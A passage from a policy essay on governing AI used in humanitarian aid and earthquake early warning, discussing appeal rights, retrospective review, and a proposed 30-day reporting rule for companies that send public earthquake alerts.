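The study is better evidence about failures that become public. Outsiders seem to expose most of those, as the BBC did in Turkey and travellers did in Canada. An operator that wants to learn of its faults early should therefore make it easy for outsiders to report them, and count the reports every day.

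### Whether review afterwards protects anyone

Vinck and Pham (2026) argue in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* that retrospective oversight gives "weak protection" when people have little power over the organisations that use AI on them. They want agencies to settle, before the system starts, who can challenge a decision and who must put it right. They say an AI system that helps decide who gets aid should not go ahead unless people have a meaningful appeal and a human has clear authority to reverse the result.

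This is persuasive for aid programmes, because an agency can often find the days or weeks it needs to design an appeal route before the first payment. In a sudden disaster, however, waiting for a complete appeal system could leave people hungry. The agency could then start with payments only, and delay any automated rejection or removal until the appeals staff are ready.

The same condition would rule out earthquake alerts, because nobody can appeal against an alert, or a missing one, in the few seconds before the shaking. A review after each major event is the only way to judge how these systems performed.

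Such a review protects people in the next earthquake, so its value depends on how quickly it leads to a repair. Suppose a fault ruins the alerts for two large earthquakes a year worldwide. On average, a repair after six months would allow one more failure, and a repair after 29 months would allow nearly five.

Governments can make the review faster by agreeing on its terms before an earthquake. They could require any company that sends public earthquake alerts to report, within 30 days of a major earthquake, its magnitude estimates, how many alerts it sent at each level and when it sent them. A public seismology agency could compare this data with where the shaking was strong and publish the results. A company might withdraw a free service from a country that asked for too much, and some countries that use these services have no other warning system. The request should therefore be small,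 and governments that rely on the same service could make it together.
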